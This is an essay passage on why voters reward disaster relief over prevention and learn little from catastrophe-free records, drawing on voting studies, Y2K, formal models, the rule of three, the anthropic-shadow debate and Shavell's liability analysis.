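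Legislatures can also pick a good moment to ask voters to pay for prevention. In January 2005, California officials described the flood risk in the state's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action had to wait until the whole country had seen levees fail in Hurricane Katrina. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote. A poll two weeks earlier had found 60 per cent support among decided voters, so most people who told pollsters they supported the measure probably voted for it.

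These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Voters deciding on a ballot measure read a description of the levees and consider only that question, and participants in the governor experiment also learned exactly what the governor had done. In a presidential election, voters don't get a list of flood works in their county, and they have the economy and many other issues to consider. People could therefore want prevention and still give presidents no votes for it.

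### Whether voters only lack the news

Gilens and colleagues think that missing information explains much of the gap. Other surveys support at least their premise that voters do not dislike prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and relieving them. The median person gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, while Gilens and colleagues read it as mass support. Gilens and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. Even an equal split would therefore be a very large shift towards preparedness. In *Prevention or relief?* (2026), an experiment about a fictional community facing a flood, Americans also did not support relief more than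 prevention.

Telling people how much preparation can save also increases their support for it. Bechtel and Mannino told some people that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These people gave preparedness about $5 million more on average, raising it from about $44 million to about $50 million. Living through a disaster made no consistent difference, whether the researchers used people's own reports or records of local damage, apparently because the experience doesn't show people how much preparation would have saved.

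They also found that public enthusiasm had limits. When they described a dam that would cost $2 million and reduce damage by $20 million, more than 30 per cent of people opposed it or were indifferent. They had told people that the river flooded only once every ten years, and that some thought the dam was not worth building for that reason.

Politicians may be part of the problem. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. They found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same research shows that legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. That belief could sustain itself, because legislators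 who think prevention wins no votes have little reason to publicise it. Voters then don't hear about it and can't reward it at the next election, which seems to confirm the belief.

Publicity may not win as many votes as the governor experiment suggests. Large projects are the most likely to make the news, but Healy and Malhotra found that they won no more votes than small ones. The people in these surveys also judged the spending without knowing how things turned out. A real governor runs for re-election years later, when voters have paid for the prevention and seen no disaster, and an opponent may tell them the money was wasted.

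### The year 2000 problem

Many computer programs once stored years as two digits, so they would treat the year 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017) recalls in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that people in the 1990s feared that the power and water would fail and that bank records would disappear. Governments and companies found and rewrote the faulty code. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion for the worldwide cost. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

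Some people quickly concluded that the effort had been needless. Robin Lee, a student writing in the *Harvard Crimson*, pointed out that Italy had spent far less than the United States and "did just fine". Lee also quoted an Italian newspaper's report that some people were calling the whole affair a bluff to make money. Comparing countries is a sensible way to look for what would have happened without the extra work. If countries that did little had no more trouble than those that did a lot, the extra work may have achieved nothing.

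But Italy is a poor stand-in for an unprepared America. Countries that spent less may have relied less on vulnerable computers. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* attributed its gloomy forecasts for other countries partly to poor information about that reliance. Foreign firms may also have been running software that its makers had already repaired for American customers. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because people were too embarrassed to talk about it. If he was right, comparing reported failures understates the value of the repairs.

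Thomas, who had worked on the repairs, wrote in the Gulf Times that they prevented tens of thousands of failures. One failure they missed was in a medical screening program that had worked perfectly for a decade. From January 2000 it made errors, and women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. This case proves that the fault was real and could do serious harm, but not that $300 billion was the right amount to spend. Thomas grants that some suppliers used the scare to sell unnecessary upgrades.

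Nobody in authority tried very hard to find out whether the Y2K spending had been necessary. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the federal government's $8 billion had not been wasted. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), the committee based this on the large sums that private companies had spent and did not examine the government's own spending. Slate adds that the Senate avoided the question in its report and that no other body had taken it up since. In *Apocalypse then*, Faber (2025) was still asking whether the bug had been a hoax.

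### A ruler who knows the risk

Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, model this kind of doubt. A ruler can either do nothing or prevent a possible disaster at a cost to the voters. A competent ruler knows the risk in the current term, p′, while voters and incompetent rulers know only the average risk, p. On election day, voters see whether the ruler acted and whether a disaster happened.

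If the ruler did nothing, people find out whether action was needed, but if the ruler acted, there is a chance y that they never do. Fishman and Klunover give the example of a floodgate. If the gate keeps out all the water, people may never learn whether there would have been a flood, whereas if a little harmless water gets past, they can see that the gate saved them.

Backward-looking voters in this model keep a ruler whose choice looks right given what they know on election day. They dismiss a ruler who did nothing before a disaster, or one who acted if they learn that no disaster was coming. If they never learn whether one was coming, they give the ruler the benefit of the doubt. Competent rulers act when the risk is high, so a ruler's decision to act suggests that the danger was greater than average.

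A ruler who does nothing therefore keeps office with probability 1 − p′. A ruler who acts keeps it if no one learns whether action was needed, or if people learn that it was. The chance of this is y + (1 − y)p′. Acting is the better choice when

y + (1 − y)p′ > 1 − p′,

which rearranges to

p′ > (1 − y)/(2 − y).

The table shows this calculation for three values of y, and then for a term in which the risk of disaster is 40 per cent.

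| Chance that no one learns (y) | The ruler acts if the risk exceeds | Chance of re-election after acting, at 40% risk | Chance of re-election after doing nothing, at 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

If voters always learn whether action was needed, the ruler does whatever is more likely to prove right, and so ignores a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If they never learn this, they reward action regardless, so the ruler acts against any risk, even one in a million.

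Voters want neither of these. Fishman and Klunover set the harm from a disaster at 1 and the cost of preventing it at p, the average risk, so prevention is worthwhile when the current risk is above average. If the average risk is 10 per cent, voters want the ruler to act whenever the current risk is higher than that. The ruler's threshold then matches theirs when y, the chance that people don't find out whether a precaution was needed, is 8/9. If people found out more often, the ruler would become too reluctant to act, because most precautions against a 15 per cent risk turn out to have been unnecessary and voters would punish the ruler for them.

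Voters who look ahead fare worse in this model. Suppose that half of all rulers are competent, that incompetent rulers always act, and that competent ones act only in the half of terms when the risk is high. Of 100 rulers, 75 act, and only 25 of those are competent. Voters who want a competent ruler will then replace anyone who acts, so rulers stop acting. If incompetent rulers never acted, voters would instead take doing nothing as a sign of incompetence, and every ruler would act. Fishman and Klunover show that with such voters, either every ruler acts or none does, whatever the risk, so competent rulers don't use what they know about it.

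All of this assumes that voters see the action, which Gilens and colleagues doubt. If voters know only that no disaster happened, removing a 1 per cent risk raises the mayor's chance of re-election by one percentage point at most, which is too little to motivate much effort. The mayor does even worse if voters notice the tax but not the wall.

Voters may also not give rulers the benefit of the doubt. In the model, voters who never learn whether a precaution was needed assume that the ruler had good reason to take it. After the year 2000, many people assumed the opposite. Fishman and Klunover acknowledge that their result may not hold when voters think prevention costs too much for the average risk, because an informed ruler's decision to act may not be enough to change their minds.

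### Suspicion of the big spender

Voters may also question a ruler's motives for spending on prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, analyse a model in which politicians know their own motives and voters do not. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents underspend on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would even punish an incumbent who spent more.

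Voters can have good reason to reject a mayor who spends more on protection. Suppose that of 100 politicians, 80 are public-spirited and 20 want large budgets so that they can reward friendly contractors. A sea wall suits the second group because residents can't easily check whether the town needs it. If voters expect 10 per cent of the public-spirited politicians and 60 per cent of the others to raise spending on the wall, they expect 20 politicians to raise it, of whom 8 are public-spirited. A mayor who raises spending then has a 40 per cent chance of being public-spirited, against 80 per cent for an untried challenger, so voters choose the challenger. A mayor who doesn't raise spending has a 90 per cent chance of being public-spirited and wins.

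Honest mayors who understand this keep the budget low. Voters may know that the wall needs more money, but they gain nothing by dismissing the mayor, because a new one would face the same suspicion and behave the same way. This could produce Healy and Malhotra's result even if voters are neither ignorant nor shortsighted. If incumbents rarely spend more than voters will tolerate, election returns will contain few examples of voters punishing them for doing so.

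The surveys give some reason to doubt that voters are so suspicious. Gilens and colleagues presented people with the argument that relief is preferable because prevention money is open to corruption, and people found it less persuasive than several other arguments for relief. The hypothetical governor in their study also gained support by raising taxes to pay for prevention. But this governor had no ties to the construction industry that an opponent could point out.

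Nicholas Short, one of the researchers, says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, he says that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain what it is for. Of these conditions, support from both parties would do the most to answer Gailmard and Patty's worry. If a rival who could win votes by exposing a needless sea wall supports it instead, residents have evidence that the wall is needed, which they can't get just from seeing their street stay dry. But a mayor who shares the decision with a rival also shares the credit, and so has less to gain at the election from building the wall.

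## Reading a record with no catastrophe in it

Residents whose street stays dry learn something about their mayor, because streets flood less often where mayors maintain the sea wall. How much they learn depends on how often neglect leads to a flood. A clean record is a period without the feared catastrophe, however high the risk was. If the catastrophe is rare, careless rulers have clean records almost as often as careful ones, so voters learn very little from a clean record.

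### A careful government and a careless one

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe, such as a reactor meltdown or the escape of a deadly virus from a state laboratory, is 0.1 per cent under a careful government and 1 per cent under a careless one. Voters can't see the precautions, and at first they think their government is as likely to be careful as careless.

The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 0.999⁴, or 0.996, under the careful government and 0.99⁴, or 0.961, under the careless one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04. Voters who started the term 50 per cent confident that their government is careful end it 51 per cent confident. Those who started at 20 per cent end just below 21 per cent.

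These voters are reasoning correctly, but their evidence is weak. If 1,000 careful and 1,000 careless governments each served one term, 996 of the careful ones and 961 of the careless ones would finish without a catastrophe. Voters who dismissed only the governments that had a catastrophe would remove just 39 of the 1,000 careless ones, and being careful would raise a government's chance of re-election by 3.5 percentage points.

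Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds by about 1.009. Voters need odds of 19 to 1 to be 95 per cent confident. Reaching those odds takes about 325 such years in a row under governments of the same kind, and Americans have been electing presidents for less than 240 years.

One catastrophe has a far larger effect. It is ten times as probable in any year under the careless government, so it lowers voters' confidence from 50 to 9 per cent. Their confidence would take about 254 years without a catastrophe to return to 50 per cent. Confidence in a government's precautions will therefore tend to rise slowly for a long time and then fall sharply, even if the precautions never change.

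The table repeats the calculation for more common and rarer catastrophes. Voters start at 50 per cent in every row.

| Yearly risk under a careful / careless government | Confidence after four clean years | Clean years needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after a catastrophe in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 10% | 59% | 31 | 9% |
| 0.1% / 1% | 51% | 325 | 9% |
| 0.01% / 0.1% | 50.1% | 3,270 | 9% |

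A catastrophe is equally strong evidence of carelessness in every row because the careless government always runs ten times the careful one's risk. The strength of a clean year as evidence of care depends on the difference between the two annual risks, which shrinks as the catastrophe gets rarer. The number of clean years voters need to recognise a careful government is roughly 3 divided by that difference. This is less than a working lifetime if carelessness causes a catastrophe every ten years or so, but more than one if it causes a catastrophe every century.

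### The rule of three

Voters may want to know how large a risk could be when nothing has happened yet, without having two kinds of government in mind. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug study finds no serious side effects. They usually use the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

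The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the risk at which a record this clean would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the drug might still cause it in one patient in 1,000, or 1,000 people among a million users. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a drug is harmless, and recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use this rule.

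No country has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945. Treating each of the 81 years since then as a trial gives an upper limit of 3/81, or 3.7 per cent a year. A constant risk that high would mean a 14 per cent chance of nuclear war in every four-year term and a 98 per cent chance within a century. So the long absence of nuclear war is compatible with a risk that almost nobody would accept.

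The record is also compatible with a much smaller risk, since 3.7 per cent is an upper limit, not a best guess. Someone who in 1945 thought yearly risks of 0.1 and 1 per cent equally likely should now be about 68 per cent confident in the lower one. So even eight decades of worldwide experience leave considerable doubt about which risk is right, though one is ten times the other.

The rule assumes that the risk is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. Nuclear risk has probably varied over time. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If nearly all the danger since 1945 had come from five such crises, the record would contain only five real trials. That is too few for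 the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45 per cent for each crisis. The clean record therefore can't refute Kennedy's estimate.

When a technology is changing fast, its risk can't be assumed to be constant. Suppose a new technology carries a 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe in its first year, and the risk doubles every year as the technology becomes more powerful. The chance of seven years without a catastrophe is 99 per cent, but the chance that the next seven are also clean is only 7 per cent. People would feel safer each year as the record grew longer, even though the danger was rising. A clean record only limits how high the average risk is likely to have been over the years it covers, and that average is a poor guide to later years if the risk is growing.

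Using only the most recent years avoids this problem but leaves very little data. After four years without a catastrophe, the exact upper limit on the risk is 53 per cent a year. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so the record of any one model may cover less than a year. In the National Academies' workshop report *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), one participant warns that systems keep evolving, so analysts have to redo their estimates repeatedly. New estimates help only if analysts have evidence besides the number of years without a catastrophe.

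### What people learn from experience

Most voters rely on what has happened to them and the people they know rather than calculating likelihood ratios, and experiments suggest that they take too much comfort from a short run of good luck. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices between two options. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half could sample the payoffs by pressing two buttons as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money.

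One of the problems resembles a decision about prevention. Pressing the first button always lost 3 points. Pressing the second lost nothing nine times out of ten and 32 points the other time, an average loss of 3.2, so the first button was slightly better. Of the students who read the description, 64 per cent chose the first button, compared with only 28 per cent of those who learned by pressing the buttons. In all six problems, the two groups differed in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

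The students had mostly stopped sampling too soon. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times per problem, or seven times per button. An outcome with a 10 per cent chance fails to appear in seven presses almost half the time. Across the six problems, 78 per cent of the samples contained the rare outcome less often than its true probability predicts. In the prevention problem, all 12 students who had seen fewer large losses than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

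Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75 per cent of choices, and the first half only 59 per cent. This leads people to underweight rare events even in a large sample, because a rare event has seldom happened recently. Voters seem to do the same when they judge a president's economic record mainly by the election year.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is psychological. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an argument by Fox and Hadar that people may simply see too few rare events in their small samples. Barron and Ursino think the effect goes beyond this sampling error, and later experiments that gave people both the odds and the experience support them. People chose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain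 loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds.

If sampling error were the whole explanation, governments could correct the bias by publishing good estimates of the risk. That will not be enough if people discount the rare event even when they know the odds. Sampling error alone would still be a serious problem for voters. Under a constant 1 per cent yearly risk, they have about a 60 per cent chance of going 50 years without seeing the catastrophe, and if it has never happened anywhere, they have no past case to learn from.

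The experiments used small sums of money and rare events with probabilities between 2.5 and 20 per cent, so they are only a rough guide to how voters treat a risk of one in a thousand. Voters also hear warnings, and people who learn about a rare event from a description tend to give it too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this could explain some disagreements about vaccines. Parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while their doctor may have vaccinated children for years without seeing one. Public concern about a new danger may likewise start too high and fall too low as uneventful years pass. Concern about levees in New Orleans declined within three years of Hurricane Katrina, which fits the second half of this pattern.

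### The anthropic shadow

Some catastrophes may be missing from the record because nobody would have survived to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads people to underestimate how often such catastrophes occur, a bias they call the anthropic shadow.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out a simple version. Let P be the chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if one happens. The probability that survivors find an eruption in their past is

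PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The true risk, P, is larger than this by a factor of

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Ćirković imagines an eruption at least as large as that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. He sets the probability of the eruption, P, at 0.5 and the probability that people survive it, Q, at 0.1. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption and would still have people. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 inhabited planets, only 50, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true risk, one in two, is 5.5 times as high.

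The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If an eruption always killed everyone, no survivor would find one in the past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history of how likely an event is if it would certainly cause human extinction. On this view, a government that gambled with extinction and survived would have a record as free of catastrophe as one that took no risk, so voters could learn nothing from either record.

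*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tries to use the Earth's age to avoid this problem. If something often destroyed planets, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that such catastrophes strike less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objected that the argument works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped a planet from forming.

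### Why the shadow may not exist

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no such correction is necessary. He says people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. To see how this works, suppose there is a larger set of planets, 1,000 with a 50 per cent risk of an eruption and 1,000 with a 10 per cent risk. As before, people survive one eruption in ten.

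| What happens | High-risk planets | Low-risk planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

People who find no eruption in their past could be on any of 1,400 planets, 900 of them low-risk, so they should be 64 per cent confident that theirs is low-risk. They would reach the same answer if eruptions were harmless. People who do find an eruption should think they are five times as likely to live on a high-risk planet as on a low-risk one (50 planets to 10). The ratio would be the same if eruptions were harmless (500 to 100), because deadly eruptions remove nine-tenths of the planets with eruptions from both the high-risk and low-risk groups.

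Ćirković's factor of 5.5 correctly describes how seldom survivors would find an eruption if they already knew that the risk was 50 per cent. But people who don't know the risk must also consider that they were more likely to survive if it was low. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so with a long enough record, the frequency of past eruptions is a reliable guide to the risk, just as the frequency of heads is for a coin.

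Thomas adds that a Martian studying the Earth's history could plainly treat a lack of eruptions as evidence that they are rare. An Earthling with the same information should agree, even though only the Martian would have survived a fatal eruption.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) makes a similar argument with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. Someone picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence about which gun they had picked, they would have no reason to keep it for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000. In the comments, Jonas Moss first defended the view that a survivor learns nothing, but then agreed that it led to incoherent decisions.

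Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023) applies the argument to the Cold War. Suppose the war had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Survival is 90 times as probable under the lower risk, so survivors should think there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the risk was 99 per cent. Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, but Taylor shows that the two leading principles give the same answer here.

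Defenders of the shadow can reply that the universe may contain many inhabited planets. Some would then escape catastrophe even if the risk were very high, so it would be less surprising that somebody survived. Crisford found that this reply works only if people think of themselves as a random draw from all observers at the same stage of their planet's history. That choice seemed arbitrary to Crisford, who could not see how to define the same stage for people and aliens.

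Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, started a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about Thomas's paper. Lukas Finnveden worked out a case with two planets and a yearly risk of either 50 or 10 per cent. Survival lowered the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 38.5 per cent on one leading principle and to 35.7 per cent on the other. Trammell argued that even this small difference between the principles had a separate cause, the "doomsday argument" that people are more likely to find themselves in a world where few people ever live. Will Howard objected with a game in which survivors seemed bound to make bad decisions by trusting their record, but he withdrew the objection after simulating the game.

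After the debate, Scott Alexander still thought the shadow might be real if one accepts assumptions about as strange as those behind similar puzzles. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. The critics have the better argument because it needs only the ordinary rules of probability, while a large shadow depends on an unusual way of counting observers.

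### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they rule out anything higher with near certainty. At 1 in 87,000 it is one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that too. The rule of three gives a similar upper limit of about 1 in 67,000. This method covers all natural hazards, including any nobody has thought of.

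They tested how much the anthropic shadow could bias their estimates. A species might need a long time to develop language and science before it could study its own past, so every species able to do so would find a long record of survival. They modelled this delay in four ways. In the simplest model, science begins by chance at a constant rate, and correcting for the shadow less than doubles their upper limits, even if science would normally take billions of years to appear.

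The correction is small because a species facing a high risk of extinction has to develop science quickly or not at all. Suppose such species typically last 1,000 years, while science typically takes a million years to develop. The few that develop it will mostly do so within a couple of thousand years, so they will have only a short past. A species with a past of 200,000 years is therefore unlikely to be one of them.

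The shadow becomes large only if science almost never appears early, for example because it always takes close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas argues that even a fixed delay would make no difference, because if people discover that their species needed 200,000 safe years to reach this point, those years are still evidence that the risk was low.

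*Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both also fit well within the limits, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider them less vulnerable to the shadow because human scientists could have existed even if *Homo erectus* had died out sooner.

### What holds on either view

For most disasters that voters worry about, it makes no practical difference who is right. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening and people have a 99 per cent chance of surviving it, Ćirković's factor is only 1.01. Reactor meltdowns, most pandemics and many possible nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to remember them, so their absence from the record is ordinary evidence.

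The two views differ most about catastrophes that would kill everyone, but even there the difference is small over a single term. In the example of the careful and careless governments, four years without a catastrophe raise a voter's confidence that the government is careful from 50 to 51 per cent if Thomas is right, and leave it at 50 if the strictest version of the shadow is right.

Both sides also agree that humanity's long survival is no guide to dangers that earlier generations never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limits only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, which excludes nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI. They point out that even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, Kennedy's odds of war would put the risk of extinction in 1962 at more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. For dangers this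 new, voters need evidence that accumulates faster than years without a catastrophe, such as reports of near misses, to tell a careful government from a careless one.

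## Acting when no later vote can punish or correct

Voters who learn little from a clean record about how careful a ruler is might still make rulers careful by threatening to remove whoever is in office when a catastrophe happens. The threat works as long as rulers fear removal enough to take precautions.

Suppose voters keep every government that finishes its term without a catastrophe and remove all others. In the earlier example of careful and careless governments, care then lowers the chance of removal over four years by only about 3.5 percentage points. Under the effort condition, a ruler takes care only if the effort required, measured in the same units as the value of office, is less than 3.5 per cent of that value. The mayor who valued office at 10 was willing to put 2 units of effort into the water supply, but would put in no more than 0.35 to guard against a catastrophe this rare.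 That limit would rise to about 3 if both governments' risks were ten times higher, and fall to less than 0.04 if they were ten times lower.

Real voters are less strict than this. Even deadly disasters have usually reduced incumbents' vote share by only a few points. If a catastrophe led to defeat only half the time, the mayor's limit would fall from 0.35 to 0.175.

Citizens should want rulers to spend much more on preventing rare catastrophes. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), the American judge and legal scholar Posner imagines a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or an average of 2,500 a year. He argues that preventing many of those deaths at a moderate cost would clearly be worthwhile. A warning system that saved half the victims would save an average of 5,000 lives per four-year term. But a tsunami would strike in only about one term in 25, so in the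 other 24 the ruler would have paid for a system that saved no one.

### Harm that appears after the ruler has left

These calculations assume that a catastrophe happens in the same term as the carelessness that caused it, but a leak or a design fault can take years to do visible damage. If only one catastrophe in five happened in the same term, care would lower the mayor's chance of removal by 0.7 points, and the mayor would accept a cost of only 0.07. If the damage always appeared after the mayor's last election, the threat of removal would give the mayor no reason to take care.

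Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, describes dangers of this kind in US government research. NASA has launched spacecraft powered by plutonium, and critics say that one breaking up in the atmosphere could cause millions of cancers. Nobody would be able to trace a particular death to the launch. Johnson also quotes Posner as saying that politicians with limited terms have "foreshortened political horizons". They give little weight to unlikely disasters because neglecting precautions will probably not harm their careers.

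Postponing a cost can also win votes now. Friedman's *Political Time Horizons* gives the example of a governor facing a strike threat from teachers or police. Higher pay would require unpopular taxes or cuts, while higher pensions leave most of the bill to later governors. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, from *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, incumbents spend too little on policies that bring benefits later because they want to look competent before the election. Saving money on safety is even easier to hide than a pension bill, which an opponent can add up and publish, because neglecting a precaution may never lead to any harm.

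### A penalty with an upper limit

Removal from office is the same punishment however many people die, as with the mayor who neglected the sea wall. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed a similar limit in accident law, where people can't pay more than they own. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000.

Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the damage it would do and y the assets of the person who might cause it. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. But a person who must pay for any accident, has less than L and is indifferent to risk will minimise

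x + p(x)y.

One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, and a safety system would lower its probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The system would prevent an average of $90 million in damage but save the company only $900,000, so the company won't install it if it costs $5 million.

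The company may also build a plant that it shouldn't build at all. Without the safety system, the average damage is $100 million, of which the company expects to pay only $1 million. It would therefore build the plant for a profit of $2 million. Similarly, a ruler whose worst penalty is losing office has too little reason to run a dangerous programme carefully or to ask whether to start it.

Shavell discusses several remedies, but most are hard to apply to rulers. For example, courts can make people pay for harm only if they were negligent. This gives people a stronger reason to take care, because careful people then pay nothing. A similar rule for voters would barely help with the two governments. If voters forgave careful governments for any catastrophe, taking care would cut a government's risk of dismissal from 3.9 per cent to zero, instead of cutting it by 3.5 points.

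Compulsory insurance makes companies pay for a risk in advance, through premiums that fall if the insurer can see them taking care, but rulers have no equivalent. The law can also require a company to have enough assets to pay for an accident, but no office is valuable enough for losing it to match the deaths of millions. Doubling the value of office to 20 would only raise the cost our mayor accepts from 0.35 to 0.70.

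Extending liability to people who can control the person at fault is more promising. A party that expects to contest elections for decades has more to lose from a delayed disaster than a leader who is about to retire, so it may restrain the leader. Prison is another possible penalty, but it also has an upper limit, and the courts would have to survive the catastrophe to impose it. Safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring precautions before any accident, but regulators must know which precautions to require and be able to enforce them.

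Governments don't always apply such rules to themselves. Johnson notes that American regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, while government agencies decide for themselves whether their experiments are safe enough. He proposes letting courts review those decisions in advance, because nobody could pay compensation if an experiment ruined the planet.

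Shavell's comparison leaves out conscience and reputation. A ruler may care deeply about the public, or dread being remembered as the person who let millions die, and these motives can grow with the size of the disaster. Voters who rely on these motives depend on selection rather than sanctioning. They need to have chosen a conscientious ruler, and a clean record does little to help them identify one.

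### Whether rulers would fear for their own lives

Rulers have another reason to be careful if the catastrophe would kill them too. Suppose a ruler values office at 10 and staying alive at 1,000. If carelessness adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, the ruler should be willing to give up as much as 35 to avoid it, a hundred times what the threat of removal can justify. If the danger is large and the ruler believes in it, self-preservation could motivate much of the care that elections can't.

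A ruler's wish to survive is a weaker check on small risks that bring the ruler private benefits. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and success would bring the ruler prestige worth 1. If the ruler values their own life at 1,000, the expected loss from the risk of death is only 0.1, so the ruler goes ahead. A citizen who values their life equally but would gain only 0.01 should reject the project.

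Johnson illustrates the problem with the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the space shuttle's flight deck to watch its return through the atmosphere. His assigned seat was beside the escape hatch, which the crew depended on him to open in an emergency. He accepted a slightly higher risk of death for the view, but he also raised the risk for the six other astronauts. Mullane later doubted that the escape system would have saved anyone, so the added danger may have been small.

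A much larger group shared the risk in 2000, when a US government laboratory started a new particle collider. Some physicists had wondered whether it might create a kind of matter that would slowly destroy the Earth. One safety calculation put the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000, which the laboratory's report considered a comfortable margin. Its writers later lowered the figure to 1 in 100,000. Johnson points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone works out to more than 700,000 deaths on average, without suggesting that disaster was likely. The physicists would have died with everyone else, but they also stood to gain more from the experiment than most people.

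The benefits of taking a risk may also come long before the danger. Mullane recalled that astronauts were terrified to say anything that might lose them their place in line for a flight, although they would be the first to die in an accident. People can also misjudge the danger to themselves. The chemist George Kistiakowsky watched the first atomic bomb test from an exposed mound five miles away because he expected an explosion of about 1 kiloton, but it measured 18.6 kilotons.

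Self-preservation also does not restrain rulers who expect to survive the catastrophe, whether in a bunker or in permanent control of the country. What a ruler has to fear therefore depends on the kind of catastrophe.

### Three kinds of irreversible catastrophe

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can go back in time. In the narrower sense used here, an irreversible catastrophe is a harm after which people can't restore the earlier state. It might kill everyone, end people's power to vote rulers out, or leave both people and elections in place but do permanent damage.

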